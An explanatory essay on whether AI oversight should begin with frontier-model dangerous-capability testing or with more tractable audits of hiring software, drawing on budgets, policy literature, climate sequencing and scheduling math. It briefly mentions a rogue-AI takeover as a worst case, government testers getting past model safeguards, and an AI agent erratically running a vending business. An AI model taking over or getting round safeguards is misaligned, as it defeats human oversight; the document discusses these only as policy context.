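# Whether oversight of AI should begin with the highest-risk uses or the most tractable ones

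## What it means to choose an order for AI oversight

AI oversight means setting requirements for companies that develop or use artificial intelligence, checking whether they meet them, and acting when they do not. Several governments have set up bodies to do parts of this work. These bodies cannot look into everything at once, so each has to decide where to begin.

Suppose an overseer has one team of twenty people and two possible jobs for it. One job is to test frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time) for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause mass harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. A structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, is called an evaluation. The other job is to audit hiring software, which employers use to sift applications, and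 find out whether it rejects qualified women or older people more often than other applicants. The team can't do both jobs properly in the same year.

Under a risk-first order, the team starts with the frontier models, because the worst possible harm there is far greater. Under a tractability-first order, it starts with the hiring software, because auditors have a fair idea of how to measure the bias, employers can fix or drop a bad program, and a young institution can learn on a problem it can handle. Some of that learning may carry over. If the team learns enough from the audits to finish the later frontier tests in nine months instead of twelve, the spillover (the share of the later work that the team saves) is 25%.

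Either order has to work within a limited oversight capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, tests, access, money and legal powers that an overseer can use in a given period. These are poor substitutes for one another. For example, an overseer can do little testing unless it has both the legal right to see a company's model and staff who can run the tests.

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Tractability is how much harm a given amount of capacity can prevent. It depends on the available remedies, on legal power, and on measurement maturity, which is the degree to which a risk has tests that are valid, repeatable and agreed on. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous capabilities have an expected harm of 1,000 units a year and biased hiring software 100. If a year of the team's work removes 1% of the first harm or 20% of the second, the team prevents 10 units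 by testing models or 20 by auditing hiring software, so the larger risk is less tractable. If testing removes 3% instead, it prevents 30 units, and both orders start with testing models.

Real overseers have no such units for comparing a wrongly rejected applicant with a death in an epidemic, and the 1% would be a guess. An overseer that distrusts the probabilities can rank risks by their worst case instead. This is still a risk-first order, but it may give a different list.

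### Ordering, selection and allocation

*Getting Our Priorities Straight* (Driesen 2001), an article on American environmental law, distinguishes three meanings of "setting priorities." Ordering means planning to do every task, but in sequence. The team of twenty could oversee frontier models this year and hiring software next year. Selection means doing some tasks and not others. The team could oversee frontier models and never hiring software. Allocation means deciding how much time or money each task gets. The team could assign fifteen people to one and five to the other.

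Deciding which AI uses to oversee first can turn into deciding which to oversee at all, without anyone intending it. Driesen gives the example of a young father who eats out so often that he may have nothing left for his child's education, though he never chose against it. The same has happened on a larger scale in pollution law, where Congress often gave big polluters early deadlines and small ones later deadlines or none. In 1972 it told the Environmental Protection Agency to list toxic water pollutants and regulate them within 90 days, but the agency listed nine, over a period of years. The agency also regulated just seven hazardous air pollutants in two decades, while people went on breathing the others. Congress lost patience in 1990 and listed 189 itself.

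The agency did not necessarily think the remaining pollutants were harmless. Driesen warns against inferring priorities from results, since an agency can fail at a task it cares about, and here missing data on health effects was part of the problem. Budgets are no better as evidence. A lawyer spends more hours on an antitrust case than on a simple divorce because it requires more work, and an overseer may spend most of its money on frontier models only because they are harder to oversee.

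The task an AI overseer takes up first may also become its only task, because it may have no end. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated the cost of the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for the American government. It put developing evaluations and standards at $24.6 million a year, and monitoring the field and running the evaluations at $13.7 million. The development work can wind down, since IFP expects a finished set of tests to last for years before it needs a major update, which would free engineers for other things. But new models keep coming, and somebody has to run the tests on each one. An overseer that plans to move on to hiring software once it has finished with frontier models will therefore never do so unless it sets a date or reserves some staff.

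Governments also openly select which AI risks to focus on. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. The examples covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not biased hiring.

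In other cases, developers choose what gets overseen. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with whatever they happen to learn about and whatever a company conceals goes unregulated. An overseer's own ranking of risks has little effect if the overseer sees only what companies choose to show it.

### Uses, capabilities and the phrase "high-risk"

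The two jobs in the example also differ in kind. Hiring is a use of software by an employer, and the harm falls on the applicants the employer turns down. Skill at cyberattacks is a capability, which a model has whether or not anyone sells it for that purpose. A regulator has to reach a great many employers, banks and schools to oversee uses, but it can start overseeing capabilities with the few companies that train the most advanced models.

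The term "high-risk" can cause confusion because it has a specific meaning in EU law. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most of the substantive duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain existing EU product laws, or if its maker intends it for one of eight listed areas, which include education, hiring and the administration of justice. A system can meet this definition even if nobody thinks it could cause a catastrophe. The Act deals with the most advanced general-purpose models separately, under "systemic risk", and identifies them mainly by their capabilities, using the computing power spent on training as a proxy. So a lawyer in Brussels would take "begin with high-risk AI" to mean auditing hiring software, while a safety researcher at an AI company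 could easily take it to mean testing models for bioweapons knowledge.

Sorting uses into the right class also takes capacity. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 AI uses in which nearly 40% did not fit conclusively into any of the Act's categories.

EU rules generally avoid the choice between the two jobs by giving them to different regulators. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on high-risk uses, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces those on general-purpose models. But when one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office enforces both sets of rules. This would apply to a developer that sold a hiring tool running on its own frontier model, though the duties for high-risk uses do not start to apply until December 2027.

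### Where the two orders part

A larger risk is not always harder to act on. The grid below roughly places four examples by the size of the harm and by how much an overseer can do about it now.

| | Low tractability | High tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Greater harm | Help with biological weapons: vaccines, stockpiles and other defences have long lead times | Cyberattack skills: defenders with early access to a model can find and patch flaws |
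| Smaller harm | Erratic failures of AI agents on minor errands | Bias in hiring software: auditors can compare outcomes, and employers can change the program |

The cyber example comes from Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe it as in some ways easy to deal with. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and others used a private version to find security flaws in their own software, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. They expect biology to be harder, and say that a government that waits for the dangerous model before preparing its defences will be years too late.

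AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision, already do minor jobs as well. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine as an agent, and it sold metal cubes below cost. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues call the losses trivial but worry about the same unpredictability in more important jobs. They also argue that the AI Act's performance measures are poorly suited to such agents.

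Both orders put cyberattack skills near the front and vending machines near the back. They differ on biological weapons and biased hiring. Starting with the highest risk puts biological weapons first, while starting with the most tractable puts biased hiring first. Much of the disagreement is about where a risk belongs in the grid, which depends on how experts rank the harms and on what today's tests can measure. A better test or a new legal power can also move a risk to the right in the grid by making it easier to oversee, even though the risk is no smaller.

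### How much capacity there is

The order matters mainly because overseers are short of staff. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and a loan from a government technology fund brings the total to about $15 million. IFP estimates that a technical employee's full cost is about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

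The center, now called CAISSI, has seventeen assignments under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It did not choose them, which shows that others partly decide the order of an overseer's work. *Careers at CAISSI*, a page that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), updated in late September 2026, describes six small teams, none of them hiring. Companies submit their models voluntarily, but NIST reported in May that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. By November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

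IFP estimates that all the assignments together would cost $84 million a year. This is an advocate's figure, since IFP wants a bigger center, but IFP built it up from staffing costs and checked it against comparable organisations. Its cheaper $26 million version is more useful for the question of order, because it shows which tasks a tight budget can cut without anyone voting against them. The smaller center would still run core evaluations for weapons and cyber risks and look for backdoors in foreign models. It would not add AI incidents to industry standards for incident response, and it would do almost nothing for a proposed clearing house where banks and utilities could share reports of AI-enabled attacks.

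The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, close to the cheaper version. A bill that the House science committee approved in June would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call quotes him as conceding that no one can yet know how much the center needs.

UK AISI is much larger than CAISI. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The ratios probably differ because Transformer counts the loan, and both imply a British budget between $80 million and $90 million. UK AISI also lists over £15 million in grant funding, which is more than CAISI's appropriation for a year, though the grants may run for longer. The difference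 in resources seems to affect their work. Transformer notes that the safety documents for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have passed on findings that the companies did not publish.

The EU AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, short of its goal of 140. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that these staff are spread over six units, one of which promotes "AI for Societal Good", and that only two units deal with the rules for AI agents. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. METR, a private organisation that evaluates a fairly narrow band of frontier risks, has 30. Pay is one obstacle, since senior technical staff earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at UK AISI,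 while METR offers $200,000 to $340,000. Another obstacle is computing power. UK AISI has priority access to national supercomputers, but the AI Act does not make clear where the AI Office would get the machines it needs.

Oversight is less developed outside these three. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness. The countries were stronger on institutions than on technical evaluation and verification. About two thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws, policies and ethical rules. Fewer than 40% had them for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and related testing, about a quarter for reporting incidents, and about a fifth for controlling how companies deploy risky systems.

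The World Internet Conference used only public information and says the results are not a ranking. The method may exaggerate the gap, since statutes are public and a good testing team can be nearly invisible. But the finding fits Leicht and Phillips-Robins's view that neither the government nor outside evaluators in the United States can yet test models at scale before release. If the gap is real, people who can design and run a test are scarcer than laws and standards bodies, and frontier testing relies on those people more than most audits of hiring software would.

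## The arguments for each order

Miles Brundage argues in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* (2026) that there are also too few qualified people to audit hundreds of AI companies rigorously for every kind of risk, so auditors should concentrate on the top few dozen companies, or fewer, and on a narrow set of risks. Brundage runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. He shares the concern about the 70th most capable company, but says it is now too late to cover it. He thinks the realistic aim is for the 7th to have its biggest risks under control, and that even this is uncertain.

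Brundage argues for triage in AI policy, like that used by doctors who cannot treat every patient. The goal is to "80/20" AI policy, or deal with 80% of the risks for 20% of the effort that a slower-moving world would have made. The numbers are figurative, but Brundage acknowledges that this approach would probably fail to prevent widespread addiction to AI, a botched overhaul of schools, an unjust economic transition, and terrorist attacks that kill thousands or even millions. In Driesen's terms, this is selection as much as ordering, since Brundage sets no date for getting to the 70th company.

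### The case for starting with the gravest risks

Brundage's essay is a call to action, but one can reconstruct the wider case for a risk-first order as four premises:

- Some harms are irreversible.
- The danger is growing.
- Capacity that an overseer spends on lesser risks is lost to greater ones.
- Overseers learn best on the problem that matters most.

Someone who accepts all four will start with dangerous capabilities, even if the first attempts are clumsy.

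An employer that discovers bias in its hiring software can fix the program, reconsider rejected applicants and pay compensation, but no similar remedy exists after an engineered epidemic. Brundage's worst cases are an AI-enabled biological weapon that kills billions, a takeover by rogue AI, and a stable worldwide dictatorship. Each would remove many of the people or institutions that normally learn from a disaster and correct the mistake.

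Irreversibility alone does not single out these three, though, since deaths in a smaller terrorist attack are also irreversible. The worst cases stand out mainly by their size, and an overseer may not be able to do much about an enormous harm. In the example of the team of twenty, a year of testing models had to remove more than 2% of the harm to beat auditing hiring software. A defender of the risk-first order can reply that a harm with no recovery deserves extra weight, because it also destroys everything people would have done afterwards. This seems right to a point, but if a year on hiring software made the later tests much better, the extra weight would count in favour of spending that year.

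The danger also seems to be growing. Brundage wrote in late 2024 that AI better than people at nearly every cognitive task was almost certain to arrive within a few years, and that the United States needed comprehensive regulation by the end of 2025. But growth by itself is a reason to test models later, when there is more harm to prevent. In the earlier example, a year of the team's work removes 1% of the harm from models or 20% of the harm from hiring software. If the harm from models doubles next year from 1,000 units to 2,000, a team that audits hiring software first and tests models second prevents 20 units each year, while a team that tests first prevents 10 and then 20.

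Growth is a reason to start early when preparation is slow. If a team with a year's practice can remove 3% of the harm from models instead of 1%, two straight years of testing prevent 10 units of harm in the first year and 60 in the second, more in total than either mixed order. Most of Brundage's complaints about 2025 concern slow preparation of this kind. Nobody invested heavily in making far-UVC light (which disinfects air) cheaper, or committed in advance to buying large amounts of vaccine, and work on patching open-source software had barely begun. These jobs take years, so a government has to start them before it needs the results.

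A single team that works on one risk has less capacity for others. This tradeoff is less clear for a whole government. Brundage dismisses many of the AI laws that American states passed in 2025 as counterproductive or aimed at "less urgent risks", but the people who would enforce a law on hiring software are largely employment lawyers and statisticians, few of whom could have tested a model for bioweapons knowledge instead. The EU gives the two jobs to different authorities, so it loses less by doing both.

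The argument for starting with the highest-risk uses is stronger when applied to political attention than to staff, because political attention is easier to use up. A congressional commission found in 1977 that a member of the House had 11 minutes for discretionary reading in an average 11-hour day. A legislature that has just passed one AI law may be in no hurry to consider another.

Brundage also expects the supply of auditors to grow in response to demand. If governments had created demand earlier, for example by requiring audits, the field might have grown enough to cover far more companies by late 2026. People who favour starting with tractable risks tend instead to expect that heavy demands will damage an institution that is not ready for them.

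*Development as Capability Building Foundation for Problem Driven Change* (2026), a Harvard working paper, argues that people learn more about solving public problems by working on real ones than from training or technical assistance alone. Its evidence is the reflections of people who took part in programmes built on this idea, so it is suggestive at best. USAID Learning Lab's *Program Driven Iterative Adaptation*, which introduces a talk by the economist Lant Pritchett on the same approach, summarises the underlying belief as "success builds institutions and not vice versa."

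This helps the risk-first side less than it first appears to. The working paper compares real problems with training courses, and biased hiring is a real problem too. If success builds institutions, an overseer might do best to start where it can succeed. People also learn faster when they soon find out whether they were right. An auditor can ask an employer to adjust its hiring program and see within weeks whether rejection rates change. A team that declares a model safe from misuse by bioterrorists, and then sees no attack, has learned very little about whether its tests work.

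Some work on frontier models gives quick feedback. Testers at UK AISI know at once when they have got past a model's safeguards, and the developer can then try to fix the weakness. So an overseer can practise on some parts of the gravest risks, though perhaps not on the parts that matter most.

### Arbitrary rules and false alarms

Critics of the risk-first order expect many disputes over test results, because the gravest risks often have the least mature tests. Suppose a law forbids releasing any model that substantially helps someone make a biological weapon, and two competent laboratories test the same model and disagree. The overseer can either pick one test, which the developer will call arbitrary with some justification, or do nothing.

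Brundage has a partial answer, because much of an auditor's work would not need such a threshold. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, requires companies to publish a safety policy, but Brundage says the policy can be "garbage". New York's RAISE Act will require a detailed policy from 2027, which could then be "detailed garbage". No outsider has to check whether a company follows its policy. An auditor could check that, and how well the company protects its models from theft, without deciding how dangerous any model is. Such an audit would catch a company that broke its policy, but would not establish whether the policy was strict enough.

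A false alarm may do more harm than a bad rule. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, warned of a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect. Policy groups usually hedged their claims about future dangers, but hurried officials and journalists remembered the dire scenarios and forgot the hedges. Leicht's example is AI-assisted pathogens. Advocates had used them to make AI risk vivid, and some decision-makers came to think the threat was more urgent than it was. When studies then suggested that the models of the time added little to the threat, the advocates lost credibility. Rules against future dangers are also hard to defend politically, because companies have to deal with the paperwork at once while almost nobody notices a benefit.

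Leicht thought governments should have built institutions first and left most binding rules until later. The AI safety institutes had gained expertise and respect with little opposition, and their advice would be influential once the risks became concrete. Leicht conceded that this argument is weaker if the danger rises sharply without an earlier warning.

Two years later, the question is still unsettled. Mythos gave defenders a concrete warning in time to act, so waiting for clearer evidence was not absurd for cyberattacks. Waiting would be riskier for biology, where defences take much longer to prepare. Early goodwill did little to protect the American institute, which now has no permanent leader. An overseer busy with hiring software during a serious attack would also lose credibility.

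Leicht and Brundage are both partly explaining why years of advocacy produced mostly weak laws. Leicht blamed advocates for pushing too hard too early, while Brundage blames industry lobbying and wasted time, and the weak laws are consistent with both explanations.

### The case for starting with tractable risks

People who would start with the most tractable uses worry more about the overseer than about the size of the danger. They say that a new institution is weak, and that attempting a task it cannot handle may weaken it further.

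Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, asked how poor countries and their donors could spend so long on development and still build so little administrative ability. They describe one pattern, "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government copies the outward form of a working institution and so hides the fact that its own does not work. In a second, "premature load bearing", donors and governments routinely expect far too much of a new system. As a result, the staff have no chance to learn by solving their own problems, and the system loses legitimacy and political support. The two patterns reinforce each other, because an agency that cannot do its job is under pressure to look as if it can.

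Customs records from Kenya and Pakistan illustrate how a rule can become too demanding to enforce. As the official tariff on a product rose, officers collected a larger share of the product's value, until the tariff reached about 60%. Above that, the share stopped rising. Building permits show a similar pattern. In countries where a firm that followed the law would need more than 300 days to get a permit, firms reported waiting 47 days on average, compared with 58 days where the law implied fewer than 200. The countries differ in many ways, but a likely explanation is that firms and officials made private deals once the rules became too burdensome to enforce.

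An AI overseer could fail in the same way. If Congress told it to certify every frontier model as safe, and it had no valid tests, it might just collect documents and approve them. The safety policies that Brundage calls garbage already look a little like this.

One objection is that a British or American testing institute has far more money and expertise than the ministries in these studies. That is true, but CAISI's long list of assignments suggests that rich countries overload new agencies too. A better objection is that the theory concerns how hard a task is, not how important it is. An overseer can also avoid overload by taking on a small part of a grave problem, as Brundage proposes to do with a few companies and a few risks. Someone could therefore accept everything Pritchett and colleagues say and still begin with frontier models.

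Protecting a young institution may also harm people outside it. In the First World War, General John Pershing resisted British and French demands to put American soldiers into their armies because he wanted to build a capable American army. He succeeded, but the British and French had to hold the front in the meantime, and many of their soldiers died.

In *Small Wins*, the psychologist Karl Weick (1984) gives a more hopeful reason to start small. He defines a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance." He argues that when a problem seems overwhelming, people become too agitated to think well, fall back on old habits and miss what is new about their situation. A smaller problem calms them enough to learn. A finished result also attracts allies and money, and the attempt shows who will resist and how.

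Small wins are also hard to undo. Weick borrows a fable about someone counting a thousand sheets of paper who loses track at every interruption. If the person counts them in one run, an interruption may force a recount of as many as 999 sheets. If the person sets them aside in stacks of 100, the most there can be to recount is 108 items, nine stacks and 99 loose sheets. Adding stacks of ten lowers that to 27. The interruptions Weick has in mind include a change of administration, which is a real concern for an agency whose leaders and assignments can change with the president.

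Most of Weick's evidence is anecdotal, such as Alcoholics Anonymous asking members to stay sober one day at a time, or the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency starting with lawsuits over water pollution although air pollution was more visible. The most careful example is an economist's study of five DuPont rayon plants between 1929 and 1960, in which minor technical changes accounted for over two thirds of the fall in costs. But 10 to 15 years after a major change, the minor improvements had almost stopped. If oversight works like this, small wins depend on an earlier large change.

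The theory also doesn't really support starting with easier risks. Following the political scientist Charles Lindblom, Weick says that a change is small if it affects something unimportant, or if it affects something important only a little. Running one good test on one frontier model would be a small win of the second kind. Weick adds that urgency helps people who already know what to do, so there is less reason to avoid a grave risk that has a known remedy, as when defenders patch their software. He also thinks it is impossible to plan a series of small wins towards a major change, because conditions keep shifting. That would rule out an overseer's plan to move in orderly steps from hiring software to biological weapons.

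### Climate policy as a test

Climate researchers have worked out in more detail how easy steps might lead to hard ones. Many economists think a carbon price, set through a tax or a market in emission permits, is the most cost-effective way to cut emissions, but few governments began with one. In *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (2017), Meckling, Sterner and Wagner describe how leaders such as California and the European Union first supported clean technologies, which made them cheaper and created businesses with an interest in further emission cuts.

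*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017), a working paper later published as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018), offers a general model. Four kinds of barrier limit how strict a policy can be: its cost, opposition from groups that profit from the status quo, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will free-ride. The most restrictive barrier sets the limit. If an early policy lowers that barrier, the government can make its policy stricter until it meets the next one, and then the process repeats.

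Weak institutions are the barrier most relevant to an AI overseer. Germany's environment ministry, created in 1986 after the Chernobyl accident, had little experience of energy policy when it took charge of a law supporting renewable electricity in 1991. It used what its staff learned from that law to design a successor in 2000. From 2003 it led Germany's work on emissions trading, for which it had to develop new expertise and data. Pahle and colleagues think the earlier work helped with the later work, but they admit that it is very hard to prove that one step caused the next.

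*Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (2022) said policy sequencing had become "an influential narrative without much evidence" beyond case studies and selected policies. That article and its International Monetary Fund working-paper version, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff's *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), tested the idea across countries. The three economists used a database of national climate policies, limited to the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, for which it was reasonably complete. They sorted the policies into six sectors and eight types, such as regulations, subsidies, research funding and carbon pricing. For each pair of types, they worked out which one countries tended to adopt first, then used these results to build an overall sequence from the 40,320 possible orders of the eight types.

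Fifteen of the countries had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. Carbon pricing came last overall, in every sector, and in 12 of the 15 countries. Countries took between 5 and 18 years on average, depending on the group, to move from other policies to carbon pricing.

The economists also asked whether countries with more policies were more likely to take the final step of adopting a carbon price. They counted how many of the 48 combinations of policy type and sector each country had used. Then they matched each country that adopted a carbon price with a randomly chosen country that had not done so by that year, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. The adopters had used about 11 more combinations on average. Countries that had used more combinations also tended to start with a higher carbon price, although this result was less robust.

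The pattern is real, but it is weak evidence that the early policies made the later one possible. Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim that the link is necessarily causal. The link shrank when they controlled for factors such as income, education and corruption. A government that already plans a carbon price may also pass easier policies to prepare for it. Some of the largest emitters had reached the same stage as the adopters and still had no national carbon price. The sample leaves out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Denmark and Poland because their data were incomplete, and these pioneers may be the countries most likely to break the pattern. Five of the fifteen adopters (Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Spain) got their carbon price from the same EU scheme, so the fifteen adoptions reflect roughly eleven separate decisions.

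Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020), in *Starting low, reaching high*, looked at the EU more closely, using documents and interviews with 19 experts, most of them German. Emissions trading fits the theory quite well. It began with modest targets and mostly free permits, which kept costs and opposition low, and the EU later tightened it. But the theory also predicts that companies that grew through renewable energy subsidies will become allies of carbon pricing, and for years they did not. Seven interviewees described the two camps as rivals. Leipprand and colleagues conclude that their results "do not fully support" the prediction, though cheaper renewables did make carbon pricing easier, and the renewables industry eventually came to support it.

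This rivalry is an example of lock-in, where an early choice creates interests that block a later one. Pahle and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that Germany's renewables coalition opposed stricter carbon pricing because it would replace the subsidies its members depended on. AI oversight could develop the same problem. Once a country has professional auditors of hiring software, with approved methods and paying clients, they will probably resist moving the budget to biological weapons. But entrenched interests can also protect good policy. California's renewable energy companies and electricity utilities opposed a 2010 ballot measure that would have effectively repealed the state's greenhouse gas rules, and the measure failed.

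The climate research is hard to apply to AI for a more basic reason. A subsidy for wind power and a tax on carbon both reduce the same emissions, so the early policy already achieves part of the goal, whereas auditing hiring software does nothing about biological weapons. The closest parallel to EU emissions trading would be an overseer that starts with frontier models, asks little of their developers at first, and gradually asks for more. The climate record therefore supports starting gently more than it supports starting with a different risk.

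### Staying under the streetlight

An overseer that starts with whatever it can measure may overlook more serious risks that are harder to measure. The problem can get worse with time, since each audit of hiring software produces more data and better methods for the next one, while the tests for those more serious risks stay as poor as before. The overseer can then cite its results as a reason to keep auditing the same uses.

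A defender of the tractability-first order would answer that an overseer can start with the tractable uses and still reserve some staff to develop tests for risks it cannot yet measure. This is sound, but it concedes part of the tractability-first position, because those staff are already working on the graver risks. A risk-first overseer is also tempted, though less strongly, to favor risks that are easy to measure, and may test frontier models for the dangers that are easiest to test for.

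It is also unclear how much of the early work will carry over to higher-risk uses. An overseer that audited hiring tools would learn how to get documents out of a reluctant company, write findings that survive in court, and recruit technical staff on government pay. It would not learn much about pathogens, or about how to find out what a model can do.

Weick's example from American football illustrates the difficulty. Under coach Chuck Noll, the Pittsburgh Steelers had won 59 games and lost one against teams with losing records, but had won 29 and lost 26 against teams with winning records. Weick praises them for doing the easy things consistently, and over a football season that deserves praise. But the easy wins did not make the Steelers much better than even against strong opponents. Oversight also differs from a football season because many good audits cannot make up for one catastrophe.

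Finally, an overseer that begins with easier risks may reach the most serious ones too late. Even the quickest group of countries in the climate study took about five years to get from other policies to a carbon price. At that pace, an AI overseer that started at the end of 2026 would reach the most serious risks around the end of 2031, well after Brundage expects AI to outperform people at nearly everything. An overseer could move faster. Countries that adopted carbon pricing more recently had fewer earlier policies, perhaps because they could learn from others. An overseer could also limit its work on hiring software to six months, though it would then have less time to learn.

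### Where the two sides differ on the facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much extra weight an irreversible harm deserves. Much of it, though, turns on questions that evidence could help to answer:

- How much of the harm from dangerous capabilities can an overseer prevent with the tests and legal powers it has now?
- How fast is the danger growing, and will smaller incidents give warning before a catastrophe?
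- How long does it take to build competent testing for the gravest risks, and can money shorten that time?
- Do easier tasks really use up staff, money and political attention that would otherwise go to graver ones?
- How much of what a team learns on an easier risk carries over to a harder one?
- Does a demanding mandate make a new overseer stronger, as Brundage hopes, or does it produce an agency that only goes through the motions?
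- Which costs an overseer more support, a false alarm about a grave risk or a disaster that it had put off preparing for?
- Do overseers that start with easier cases actually move on to the harder ones?

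## What scheduling models say

Suppose a workshop has one machine and several jobs waiting for it. Each job costs the workshop money every day until it is finished, and some jobs take much longer than others. *Various optimizers for single-stage production* (Smith, 1956) shows that the total cost is lowest when the workshop ranks the jobs by their cost per day divided by the number of days they need, and starts with the highest ratio. Schedulers call this Smith's rule.

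An overseer with one team can use the same rule. The jobs are risks that the team could bring under control, and each risk does harm until its job is finished. The team should therefore rank risks by harm per month divided by months of work needed. Ranking by harm alone or ease alone leaves out one of these factors.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a team has a hard task, A, such as testing frontier models, and an easier one, B, such as auditing hiring software. Leaving A undone causes 20 units of harm a month, and finishing it takes 20 months. Leaving B undone causes 3 units a month, and finishing it takes 4 months. Dividing monthly harm by months of work gives 20/20, or 1, for A and 3/4 for B, so A should go first.

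If A goes first, its harm lasts 20 months and totals 400 units, while B's lasts 24 months and totals 72, for a combined 472. If B goes first, its harm lasts 4 months and totals 12 units, while A's lasts 24 months and totals 480, for a combined 492.

The difference of 20 units comes entirely from waiting. If A goes first, B waits 20 months at 3 units a month, which adds 60 units. If B goes first, A waits 4 months at 20 units a month, which adds 80. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020), an unfinished textbook, includes a proof that extends this comparison to any number of jobs. Swapping two adjacent jobs doesn't change when any other job finishes. If the job with the lower ratio is in front, the swap lowers the total, so an order containing such a pair cannot be the best one.

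Task A is more serious than B and also more tractable, because each month of work on A ends one unit of monthly harm, compared with three quarters of a unit for B. This holds even though A takes five times as long and most people would call it the harder task.

The harm in the ratio must be the harm the work would prevent. If finishing A would remove only half the danger from frontier models, A's ratio falls to 0.5, and B goes first.

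### Adding spillover

The proof assumes that a job takes the same time whatever came before it. Spillover from B to A breaks this assumption.

Let *s* be the spillover, as a share of A's time. Write *h* for a task's harm per month and *t* for the months it needs. With B first, A finishes later by *t*(B) − *s* × *t*(A) months, and each of those months costs *h*(A). B finishes *t*(A) months earlier, and each of those months saves *h*(B). Starting with B is better when the cost is smaller than the saving:

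*h*(A) × [*t*(B) − *s* × *t*(A)] < *h*(B) × *t*(A)

Dividing both sides by *h*(A) × *t*(A) and rearranging gives

*t*(B) / *t*(A) < *h*(B) / *h*(A) + *s*

In the example, B takes 0.2 times as long as A and does 0.15 times as much harm, so B should go first if *s* is more than 0.05. Doing B first breaks even if it saves one of A's twenty months. This threshold is low partly because the two ratios are close.

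The result changes if A's harm is growing. The table shows how much total harm rises or falls when the team does B first instead of A first. In the last column, A's harm starts at 20 units a month and doubles every six months, while B's stays constant.

| Spillover | Month in which A is finished | Change in harm if A's harm is constant | Change in harm if A's harm doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
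| 0% | 24 | +20 | +965 |
| 5% | 23 | 0 | +663 |
| 10% | 22 | −20 | +394 |
| 20% | 20 | −60 | −60 |
| 25% | 19 | −80 | −250 |

At a spillover of 25%, the team finishes A in month 19, compared with month 20 if it had started with A, so starting with B is worthwhile however fast the danger grows. This holds whenever the work on B saves at least as much time on A as B takes, which here means a spillover of 20% or more. A shorter first project needs less spillover. A six-week pilot audit would only have to save six weeks of A's twenty months, or 7.5%.

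At 10% spillover, doing B first delays A by two months. If A's harm is constant, the delay adds 40 units of harm and finishing B early prevents 60, so B should still go first. But if A's harm doubles every six months, it reaches about 200 units a month by month 20, and the delay adds about 454 units, while finishing B early still prevents only 60. The best order therefore depends on how harmful A will be when the team would otherwise have finished it, rather than how harmful it is today. At this level of spillover, even slow growth reverses the result, since doing B first increases total harm if A's harm doubles faster than about every three years.

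In the earlier example, growth was a reason to test models later, because a year's work reduced only that year's harm. Here, finishing A ends its harm permanently. Real oversight falls somewhere between these two cases.

If all the harms grow at the same rate, the overseer can still rank the tasks by a ratio, but must divide each task's harm per month by 1 − 2^(−*t*/*d*) instead of by *t*, where *d* is the number of months in which harm doubles. (Lenstra and Shmoys's book gives the corresponding formula for payments that lose value over time.) When a task takes much longer than the doubling time, the divisor is close to 1, and the task's exact length hardly matters. With a doubling time of six months, A scores about 22 and B about 8. So when all the harms grow quickly and the tasks are long, the best order is close to greatest harm first, which is the strongest support these models give to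 a risk-first order.

With other patterns of growth, there may be no single ranking, because which of two jobs should go first can depend on where they fall in the schedule, as *The local-global conjecture for scheduling with non-linear cost* (2013) explains. For example, it might be best for an overseer to do a short audit before frontier testing this year, but after it two years later.

### Scheduling with learning

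Biskup (1999), in *Single-machine scheduling with learning considerations*, was surprised that nobody had yet added learning to scheduling models, given how well known the effect was in industry. In Biskup's model, a job takes less time the later it comes in the queue. For example, the second job might take 80% of its normal time and the third about 70%.

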